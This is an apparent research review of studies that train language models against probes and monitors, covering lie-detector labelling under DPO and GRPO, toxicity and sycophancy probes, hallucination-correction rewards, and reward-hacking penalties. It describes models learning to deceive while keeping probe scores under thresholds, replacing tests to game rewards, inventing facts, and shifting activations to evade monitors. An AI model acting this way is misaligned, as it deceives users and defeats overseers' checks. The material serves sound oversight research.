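With GRPO, *Avoiding AI Deception* reports deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the probe caught 60 to 70% of lies, even though the labels favoured the truth in most pairs. When the probe caught over 80% of lies, the model gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the probe got weaker, but it stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates and never passed 65%.

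Before any of this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, typically when, in the background facts, someone was forcing the assistant to lie, or when the lie was trivial. So a DPO model that lies a little under 25% of the time is about as honest as the model it started from, and the 8% in the last row is an improvement over that model.

### Why GRPO found the gaps in the probe

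Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and the reward model scored all of them, so training gave direct feedback on which lies scored highest. DPO is off-policy and used one fixed pair of answers per prompt, and it is hard to infer from a single pair why a lie was preferred. Both methods started from the same labels, so the labels contained enough information to train evasion, but DPO mostly made little use of it.

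The number of undetected lies matters too. A probe that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000 in the 58,500 pairs, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900. With only 2,900 examples, it is harder for the reward model to learn what distinguishes undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences. GRPO then needed a more sensitive probe to produce an honest model, as this explanation predicts.

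But the reward model's accuracy probably isn't the full explanation. When the probe's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the stronger reward model's success at recognising undetected lies rose from about 35% to 55%. Over the same range, the share of deceptive answers rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest gain could cause such a large increase. They also didn't vary exploration by itself, for example by running DPO on fresh pairs of the model's own answers, so some other difference between the two algorithms may contribute.

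### The KL penalty

A stronger KL penalty reduced deception more when the probe missed more lies. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 lowered the rate of deceptive answers under GRPO from a peak of 95% to 25%. Answers also became repetitive at very low coefficients. With a probe that caught about 91%, the penalty made much less difference, presumably because the reward model had learned too little about undetected lies to push the model towards them.

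The penalty keeps the model close to the reference model whether or not the reference is honest. It helps here because the reference is mostly honest.

DPO models stayed below 10% deception even with a tiny penalty coefficient, which Cundy and Gleave take as a further sign that DPO is safer. But that test used a probe with a true positive rate of about 90%, and GRPO was also fairly honest with such a probe. The test doesn't show that DPO would stay honest with a weak probe and almost no penalty.

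### What the probe could still detect

The GRPO model that lied 93% of the time had learned to keep nearly all its answers' scores below the threshold used for labelling. Many of these answers still scored well above truthful ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but also caused more false alarms. A developer who looks only at the share of flagged answers would miss this, so it makes sense to compare the whole distribution of scores with that of answers known to be honest.

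Cundy and Gleave recommend using a probe for labelling only if it catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data. They also advise off-policy training and a strong KL penalty towards a trusted, honest model. To check whether the model has adapted to the probe, they recommend separate monitoring that isn't used for labelling.

### How much expert labour the probe saves

The savings depend on how common lies are. Suppose that 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Experts would have to label about 3,000 random answers to find 300 lies, enough in Cundy and Gleave's tests for a probe that catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers. The experts would then review the answers it flags:

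120,000 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 15,000

The total is 18,000 expert labels. If the experts checked 18,000 answers at random instead, they would catch only 15% of the lies. The average reward for lying would then be 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, more than the reward for telling the truth. (The paper gives 1.475, which leads to the same conclusion.) With the probe, the average reward for lying would be −0.4.

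Half the answers in DolusChat are lies, so the probe loses this advantage. Experts would have to label 54,600 answers, and checking that many at random would also remove the model's incentive to lie. The whole calculation assumes that the model doesn't learn to evade the probe.

A variant called SOLiD-Defer drops the expert review and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is true. This would save 48,600 expert labels in the main experiment. The results were similar to the full method's for probes that caught 50 to 90% of lies. At 95%, one model lied much more, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that the false positives had given the reward model extra information about the probe.

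### Larger models and mismatched data

Cundy and Gleave tested GRPO only on models with up to eight billion weights and saw no clear effect of size. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion weights and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion. They tested a variant of GRPO but not DPO, and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

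When the probe caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. This difference isn't due entirely to the method, since before training the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. In most of the experiments, the reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did.

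They also refitted the probe on the trained models' activations, which hardly changed the measured rates for either of the two models they checked. So the original probe didn't miss lies merely because it was out of date. This is expected, because the labelling probe reads only the original model's activations.

Another of their checks suggests that the 2025 results understate the problem, because the earlier instructions to GPT-4o missed many of the subtler lies. For a model trained with a probe that caught about 70% of lies, GPT-4o rated 57.5% of answers deceptive under the earlier instructions and 74% under new ones. A human annotator, who didn't know which instructions had produced which verdict, agreed with the verdict from the new instructions in 28 of the 33 disagreements. The gap was smaller for the original model, so the old measurements were least reliable for the models that had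 learned to deceive.

As in earlier tests of deception probes, the main practical weakness was that the probes performed poorly on new kinds of data. Hollinsworth and colleagues labeled DolusChat using probes fitted to two other datasets, with thresholds set to catch 90% of lies. The table shows how many honest answers each probe flagged as lies.

| Data used to fit the probe | Llama, honest answers flagged | Qwen, honest answers flagged |
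|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK (pressure to lie) | 3.7% | 43 to 67% |
| True and false factual statements | 14% | not reported |

The models trained on these labels were about as honest as before, but experts would have had to review so many honest answers that the savings would disappear. Probes fitted to answers written by other models had a similar problem. When set to catch nearly all lies, they flagged more than half of the truthful answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself. But even when a probe flagged about half of the honest answers, SOLiD-Defer produced no more undetected deception than the full method, so the problem that Cundy and Gleave saw at 95% didn't recur.

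A less visible failure is that a probe can miss lies the model wasn't instructed to tell. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected lies in the models' own words, usually by instructing the models to deceive, but sometimes the models lied without the instruction. The probe separated instructed lies from truthful answers to the same question almost perfectly. But at its normal threshold, it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-weight model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-weight one. Many of these lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact nearly as plainly as the truthful answer did, so a few of the labels may be questionable. Still, developers most want to remove uninstructed lies, and a true positive rate measured on instructed lies could greatly overstate how many uninstructed ones the probe catches.

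In both studies, every pair contains one truthful and one deceptive answer, whereas most real pairs differ in other ways. The conversation also always includes the facts that expose the lie, so a language model reading the text could spot it, and FAR.AI expects such a monitor to beat the probe here. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how models respond to a detector's mistakes than about whether a probe is the right detector.

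### Choosing less toxic replies

In SOLiD, the probe only determines who labels an answer. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to choose the preferred answer. Because the chat version of Gemma-3-1B is rarely toxic, they used the version without alignment training and prompted it to respond to toxic online comments.

To fit a probe, they averaged the layer 20 activations over each of 500 replies and labelled the replies with a text classifier for toxicity. The model then wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred reply and the one with the highest score as the rejected reply, and they trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they repeated the process using the text classifier to choose the pairs, and again using the average score of ten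 probes, each fitted to different replies.

After training, they tested refit probes and also held-out probes, which came from the original model but had taken no part in the labelling.

| What chose the pairs | Share of toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.23 | – | – |
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
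| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on a probe's labels reduced toxicity by more than a third, while training on a text classifier's labels reduced it by about half. The classifier had an advantage because it also measured the toxicity of the final replies. Wehner and Fritz didn't expect the probe to do better, since toxicity is easy to see in text. They chose toxicity as a convenient test before trying the method on something like deception.

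The last two columns show that toxicity remained easier for probes to read after training on a probe's labels than after training on the classifier's labels. This is surprising, because training on a probe's labels might be expected to make toxicity harder for probes to read. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features the probe relies on because DPO has to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. That explanation is doubtful, because in all three cases DPO receives only the text of two replies and which one was preferred, and nothing in its loss rewards activations that a probe can read. Perhaps the classifier's labels removed the most obviously toxic replies and left borderline ones that are difficult for any probe.

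Chance could also explain these results. Each comes from a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz warn that their measurements are noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.14 is three replies. The AUROCs are probably imprecise too, because so few toxic replies were left to detect.

Even if the pattern is real, a high AUROC shows only that a probe can tell the remaining toxic replies from the others. The most important question is whether training removed the toxicity or the model still represents it internally while writing harmless text, and Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell. The distinction would matter a great deal for deception, though it may not matter much for a chatbot's manners.

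### A probe penalty in supervised fine-tuning

Wehner and Fritz also tried a more direct method, meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered data without copying its tone. They fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the score of a frozen probe to the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × p(toxic)

Here p(toxic) is the probe's output for the average activation over the training text, and λ sets the penalty's strength. They used λ = 1. When they used ten probes, they applied one at a time and switched between them during training.

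Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 0.22 to 0.38. With the penalty, the share rose to 0.35, whether the penalty used one probe or ten. The two parts of the loss conflict, since the first rewards the model for predicting toxic text and the second penalises activations that the probes score as toxic. The probes used in training lost some accuracy. The single probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A refit probe reached 0.973, so a linear probe could still detect toxicity in the activations.

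The drop from 0.38 to 0.35 is too small to count as evidence that the penalty works. In preliminary runs with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz tried three ways of combining the probes and four values of λ from 1 to 1,000. The share of toxic replies ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, and a stronger penalty did not consistently lower it. The setting they chose gave 0.37 in those runs and 0.35 in the final experiment, while fine-tuning without the penalty gave 0.40 and 0.38. Repeating the same setting changed the result by 0.02, almost as much as the 0.03 change from adding the penalty.

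## Using probe scores in reinforcement learning

An early attempt to put a probe's score into a reward came from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Human raters often like answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their ratings can end up rewarding sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a linear probe for sycophancy to the reward model's own activations and subtracted its score from the reward:

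new reward = R − λS

The adjusted reward is R − λS, where R is the original reward and S is the probe's score before the sigmoid, which is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. Suppose a flattering comment on a user's poem has R = 2.0 and S = 1.5, while a candid one has R = 1.8 and S = −1. With λ = 0.2, the flattering comment's reward falls to 1.7 and the candid one's rises to 2.0, so the candid comment now ranks higher. λ was chosen so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward between answers to the same prompt.

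Training the probe took only about 400 labelled examples. Agreeing with the user was labelled sycophantic only when the user was wrong, so some of the examples trained the probe to distinguish sycophancy from other agreement.

To test the probe-based penalty, Papadatos and Freedman had OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the winning comments followed the user's stated opinion more closely under the original reward from UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion weights, but less closely when the penalty was added. Another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy without the probe, and the penalty reduced it further.

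Choosing the best of 32 answers doesn't change any weights, so the model couldn't learn what the probe missed. The study also left the question of how much the penalty reduces performance for later work. In 2026, researchers ran a much harder test by training models on probe scores for hundreds of steps.

### Rewarding a model for correcting its own mistakes

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it makes. Checking a long answer means finding every claim in it and searching the web for each, which costs too much to repeat millions of times. They ran these checks once to label data, then trained probes to predict the labels. Gemma answered about 21,000 fact-heavy questions four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted almost five million claims from the answers and checked them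 with web search, labeling 65% as supported, 23% as unsupported and the rest as undetermined.

Training then works like this:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and a localisation probe finds the claims in it by predicting, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before.
2. A classification probe reads the activations across each claim and estimates the probability that the claim is false. Its AUROC on held-out claims was 0.94. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next step.
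3. In a separate prompt, Gemma has to decide whether to keep, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so. It writes 32 of these for each claim, so that training can compare them.
4. One reward probe grades the corrections and another grades the retractions. Each estimates the probability that Gemini would judge the error resolved.
5. These grades go into the reward for reinforcement learning.

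The localisation probe is a small transformer and the other three use attention pooling, so none of these probes is strictly linear. During training, all four read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the scores depend only on the text.

The probe's score isn't the whole reward. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions succeeded but only 15% of its corrections did, so rewarding both equally would probably have taught it to retract everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore pay less for retractions:

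reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (probe score − λ)

After each step, λ changes by 0.2 times the difference between the actual share of retractions and a target of 40%. If half the responses are retractions, λ rises by 0.02. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that scores 0.9 receives a reward of 0.52, while a correction with the same score can receive the full 0.9. The frozen Gemma also checks whether each response is readable and specific. Unreadable responses get −0.2 and vague ones get 0, regardless of their probe scores.

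### Where the 58% comes from

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. The table shows what happens to every 100 false claims the original Gemma would have made. The breakdown comes from *Features as Rewards*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company that did the research.

| Stage | False claims left | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | – |
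| Trained model writing by itself | 90 | 10 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 55 | 35 |
| After subtracting the claims that the corrections resolve | 42.5 | 12.5 |

Only the 10 points reflect a change in the model that would remain without the probes. The 35 points come from how inserted corrections affect the text that follows. After a correction, the model is less likely to build further claims on the mistake, and it may become more cautious in general. It also makes slightly fewer claims, 59.1 per answer instead of 63.6.

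The 12.5 points represent the false claims that Gemma corrected or retracted, minus the errors it introduced when the probes flagged a true claim. A retracted claim counts as resolved even though the user can still read the false statement. The probes caught 56% of false claims, and of those, Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

If the system records the corrections separately instead of inserting them in the answer, the total reduction is 31%. The original Gemma, without reinforcement learning, reached a similar total when it used the same probes and inserted its corrections as it wrote. Goodfire puts the effect on later text at 24.9 points for this version. About half of the 58% therefore comes from the surrounding system and needs no training on probe scores. The 58% also depends on extra computation during use, because Gemma writes 32 responses to each flagged claim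 and the reward probes select one. With a single response, the reduction is slightly smaller.

The side effects were small. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it hadn't reduced its errors simply by claiming less. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less.

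Prasad and colleagues also checked for probe evasion by running the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's. The responses that the probes selected succeeded just as often. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was easier for the model than changing its activations. But the probes read the frozen copy during training, so nothing rewarded the model for changing its own activations. The result comes from one training run, and it is good evidence that ordinary drift didn't break the probes but weak evidence about training on a probe that reads the model being trained.

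A further weakness is that Gemini labelled the probes' training data and also graded the final answers. If Gemini makes a systematic mistake, the probes learn it and the final test can't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### What the rewards cost

Computing rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Goodfire gives a lower figure in its summary, about $2,500 for 360 steps, and says the same budget would pay for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

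These figures exclude the cost of labelling data for the probes. The Gemini estimate is equivalent to 3.5 cents for each of 9.8 million responses. At that price, grading the roughly 660,000 responses that Prasad and colleagues collected for the reward probes would cost about $23,000. Including this cost would reduce the saving on a single run from ninetyfold to about thirteenfold, and including the checks on five million claims would reduce it further. But the labels can be reused, so the saving grows if a developer trains more than once.

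A simpler alternative is to have Gemma rate its own responses. Prasad and colleagues tested this by having the original model write 256 responses to each flagged claim and rate each one from 1 to 10. The responses with the highest probe scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those with the highest ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that didn't appear in its ratings.

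### Small models as rubric judges

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap between activations and written verdicts in much smaller models. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one question, each with a weight. The reward is the weighted average of the probabilities that the answer meets each criterion. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the reward is (4.5 + 1.2 + 1.6) / 10 = 0.73.

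The judge is a frozen Qwen3 model that reads the question, the answer and one criterion. A linear probe on the last token's activation then predicts whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met. On science questions, the probe on the 1.7-billion-weight version reached a macro-F1 of 0.835, while the same model scored 0.443 when it wrote out its verdict. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal importance, and a perfect score is 1.

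They then used the judges as rewards to train another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO. GPT-4o graded the results against the rubrics. The untrained model scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o before training (macro-F1) | Trained model's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion weights | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion weights | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion weights | 0.851 | 0.588 |
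| Probe, 8 billion weights | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdict, 8 billion weights | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate probe produced the worst of the trained models. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same extreme score, which left little training signal for GRPO. The spread of a reward probe's scores on the model's own answers may therefore matter as much as the probe's accuracy.

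The judge with written verdicts took 10.7 times as much computing time as the 1.7-billion-weight probe. Whole training runs with the judge took only 1.26 times as long, because the judging ran in parallel and the rest of the work was the same. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels, which cost $2.43, and the final scores, so this study has the same weakness as Goodfire's. However, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 blind comparisons. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

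Goodfire's probes and these rubric judges all read a frozen model. In the Stanford student report *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) instead rewarded a small model with a correctness probe on its own activations. Accuracy fell by 22 to 25 percentage points, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. They argue, but did not test, that the same probe would be safe as a baseline subtracted from a separate checker's reward.

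### Penalties for reward hacking

A probe can also detect reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduces three environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack the reward without prompting or fine-tuning to encourage it.

| Environment | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model can replace the tests |
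| Medical questions | 1.0 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
| Short biographies | Scores for detail, correctness and quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

Training used GRPO with a KL penalty, and each experiment was run with ten random seeds. On the programming problems, all ten runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking, meaning that successful hacks outnumbered correct solutions.

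The experiments used two kinds of monitor. The first was a probe with attention pooling and a small neural network, trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. It read activations from the model being trained, not from a frozen copy. The second was a 235-billion-parameter judge model that read that model's output. In the basic set-up, each flagged answer reduced the reward by 3.0, which was also the maximum reward for a correct answer.

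Neither monitor worked well. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved about as many problems as the original model. Probe evasion also occurred across the runs with the probe penalty. By the end of training, the probe's scores for the same answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, were on average 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations than with the original model's.

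### Why accuracy before training predicted so little

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes by flipping some of the true labels, so that the monitors were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. The 90% and 70% versions prevented reward hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

The rewards explain part of this. A successful hack earns 3.0 for passing the replaced tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the 90% monitor flags it nine times in ten:

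3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling. It succeeded about 35% of the time at the point when hacking usually took off, and the monitor wrongly flags it one time in ten:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

So an honest attempt gets more reward than hacking. The table repeats the calculation for other monitors, using the real monitors' error rates on programming answers before training and assuming that every honest attempt compiles.

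| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, random errors | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

With the probe, hacking was the better choice from the start, even if the model never learned the probe's weaknesses. With the judge, hacking and answering honestly were almost equally good choices, so a small drop in the judge's accuracy would have made hacking the better one. A monitor can be fairly accurate because it rarely flags honest answers, yet catch too few hacks to make honesty the better choice.

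But expected rewards can't fully explain the results, because hacking has twice the expected reward of trying under the 70% monitor, and that monitor still did no worse than the real ones. The remaining difference is that a real monitor's errors follow a pattern, whereas random errors have none for the model to learn. Some kinds of hack get past a real monitor more often than others, and reinforcement learning makes those kinds more common, as it did with the lies that Cundy and Gleave's probe missed. A monitor's accuracy before training is measured only on the answers in the test set, and training then changes the answers the model gives.

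A comparison of judges supports this. Before training, the judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were similarly accurate, at 85.7% and 85.2%. The model solved 12.7% of problems after training against the Qwen judge and 19.4% after training against the GLM judge. GLM was the more capable model and lost less accuracy during training. Adding another judge as a check may not help much either. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, three judges not used in training lost 30 to 34%.

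Better data made the probe much more effective as a penalty, but training against a probe sometimes made it worse at detecting hacks. Wong and colleagues fitted a new probe to answers from three runs that had ended in reward hacking. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, none of them hacked and the probe's scores stayed accurate. On seven new seeds, the penalty also suppressed hacking, but the probe's scores for the same answers dropped by 0.32. In another run, with a version of the original probe set to flag more answers, the model never hacked, but the probe's true positive rate on a set of known hacks fell from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the outputs would have considered these runs successful and missed that the probe had become less useful for catching later hacks. Running the probe on both the trained and the original model would reveal the change.

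Making the task easier also reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. When the untrained model could solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking. Honest attempts receive more reward on easier problems, so training can reinforce correct answers as well as hacks. Doubling the length of these runs hardly changed the result, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

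### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

A developer can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. In GRPO, a dropped answer doesn't count towards the group's average reward, and the reward doesn't make the model more or less likely to produce it. The following example compares the two methods on an invented group of four answers, without dividing by the standard deviation.

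| Answer | Reward with penalty | Compared with average (2.0) | Reward with dropping | Compared with average (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | +1.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Failed honest attempt | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Hack that the monitor misses | 3.5 | +1.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Hack that the monitor flags | 0.5 | −1.5 | – | – |

The penalty creates a gap of 3.0 between two hacks that differ only in whether the monitor flagged them. Dropping the flagged hack removes that comparison, so training is less likely to favour answers with low probe scores. But dropping it doesn't discourage that hack, and training still reinforces the one the monitor missed.

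When Wong and colleagues dropped answers flagged by the probe, the trained model's activations no longer lowered the probe's scores, but some runs still ended in hacking. Dropping answers flagged by judges had no clear benefit. Even when they used the true labels to drop every successful hack from training, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs. The labels didn't count an answer that replaced the tests as a hack if it also solved the problem or if it still failed. Those answers stayed in, and training reinforced the habit of replacing the tests.

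When the monitor's penalty accounted for more of the reward, hacking became less common, but the probe's readings drifted more. A penalty half the size of the reward for a correct answer didn't reduce hacking. With a penalty that scaled with the probe's score, up to twice that reward, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Such collapses were otherwise rare, with 12 in 670 runs across the whole study.

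### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitors for the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones. They also dropped the answers that probes flagged and chose a more capable judge.

In the medical environment, half of the patients' leading questions suggested a wrong diagnosis. The original probe penalty didn't reduce sycophancy. The improved version lowered it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but also reduced performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing performance.

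The probe's success is surprising because it was a poor detector. It was trained to detect sycophancy using other data, and its AUROC on these medical answers was 0.65. At the lower threshold, it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers but also 48% of the others. Penalising that many honest answers could have done a lot of damage, whereas dropping them mainly wastes the computation used to generate them. A weak probe may therefore be good enough for dropping answers even if it is too weak for penalising them. However, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold using labelled answers from the same environment, and a developer may not have such labels.

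The same approach failed on biographies. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where correctness is the share of claims supported by a short Wikipedia extract.

| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
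| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The improved probe reduced reward hacking by only 9 percentage points, while the improved judge reduced it by 86, almost eliminating it. Before training, the probe caught 68% of hallucinated biographies, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared as reward hacking increased. Dropping answers and using easier examples made the probe's results slightly worse here.

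A likely reason Goodfire's success with hallucinations seems to contradict this is that its probes were fitted to a larger amount of relevant data. Prasad and colleagues used millions of claims by the same model on the same kind of question, and their classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. Wong and colleagues used an existing hallucination dataset, and their probe's AUROC on the biographies was 0.68. A probe they fitted to biographies from their own training runs reached 0.918 on a small test set, but they didn't use it in training. Goodfire's frozen copy and larger model may have helped too, and no experiment has separated these factors.

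All these results come from one model with four billion weights. Each environment has a single known loophole, which makes hacks easier to define and detect than in a large training run with many different tasks.

### When checking the output is enough

A probe is useful in training only if it improves on ways of checking an answer that take less compute. A probe gave no such improvement in a small experiment that trained a half-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic task. The grader had a planted bug that made it accept one particular wrong number, and the prompt showed that number as a previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the number every time.

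A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt made no mistakes, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. On the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance, so it couldn't provide an early warning of copying either.

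The next version of the grader required several lines of working, so that a hack would have to look like honest reasoning. This should have given the probe an advantage, but the hack almost never appeared, and the model's accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces, and this model hardly ever wrote false working that led to the accepted number. A larger model might do so more often. The experiment used one small model and single training runs, so it shows only that an output check can make a probe unnecessary, not that it usually will.

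Checking arithmetic takes almost no effort, whereas checking a biography means comparing every claim with a reliable source. That effort is the best reason to use a probe for factual claims. But the judge that worked on biographies used only the prompt, the answer and a general description of the grading, without looking up any facts, so a developer should try such a judge before collecting labels for a probe.

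## Training directly against a probe in the loss function

A reward changes a model only by making some of its answers more likely than others. If a developer puts the probe's score in the loss and lets the gradient flow through the probe, training can also lower the score of an answer without changing a word of it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of the expected score into two terms:

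reinforcement term = average of (score of an answer × gradient of its log-probability)

direct term = average of (gradient of the score, with the answer held fixed)

Reinforcement learning normally uses only the reinforcement term, because it doesn't backpropagate through the score. The direct term appears only when the probe reads the activations of the model being trained and the gradient can pass through them.

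Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the probe scores that answer 2 and the harmless one −2, so the average score is 0. The reinforcement term might reduce the harmful answer's share to 10%, for an average of 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6. The direct term can reach the same average while the model still gives the harmful answer half the time, by lowering that answer's score to −1.2, since 0.5 × (−1.2) − 0.5 × 2 is also −1.6.

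The probe term in the loss can still change behaviour, because later layers use the same activations to predict the next word. But this effect is indirect, so the model's output may not change enough, or may change for the worse.

### The probe loss

The fullest test of this method is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study by Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen. They gave the models no example refusals or preferred answers, so the probes supplied the whole alignment signal. For harmfulness, they started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which its developers never trained to refuse, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, after ablating its refusal direction. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

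In the harmfulness runs, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts at each step. The probe scores every token of the answers at layer 19, with z = w·h + b above 0 if it detects harm. The loss is

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

The part with the maximum is a hinge. It is zero for any token that scores −1 or less and grows in a straight line above that. Five tokens with invented scores give:

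| Score z | 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 1.02. If the KL term is 0.05 and β is 4, the total loss is 1.22. The gradient pushes the activations of the first three tokens in the direction opposite to w and doesn't affect the other two. It pushes the token at −0.4 even though the probe already classifies it as harmless, because that token falls short of the margin of 1. Libon and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, whose gradient never reaches exactly zero, and got very similar results.

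The KL term compares the model with its original version on ordinary, harmless exchanges. It protects the model's general abilities but puts no direct limit on how its answers to harmful requests change.

They also trained against sets of 16 probes at the same layer. A set flags a token if any of its probes does, and the loss sums the probes' hinge terms, so a token that three probes score at −2, −0.5 and 1 contributes 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. To fit a set, they required that no probe flag a harmless token, and they assigned each harmful token to one probe that had to flag it. Some versions were nonlinear because a small network layer transformed the activations first.

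### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

Libon and colleagues compared three ways of handling the probe during training. A frozen probe keeps its original weights. An updated probe continues fitting from its current weights after every change to the model. A retrained probe is fitted from scratch after every change. Refitting needed no new labels, because the current model could process the same 1,500 labelled answers again.

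With frozen probes, the probe loss reached zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every kind of probe. Harmfulness here is the StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The models had evaded the probes, and a developer could not have detected this from the loss alone.

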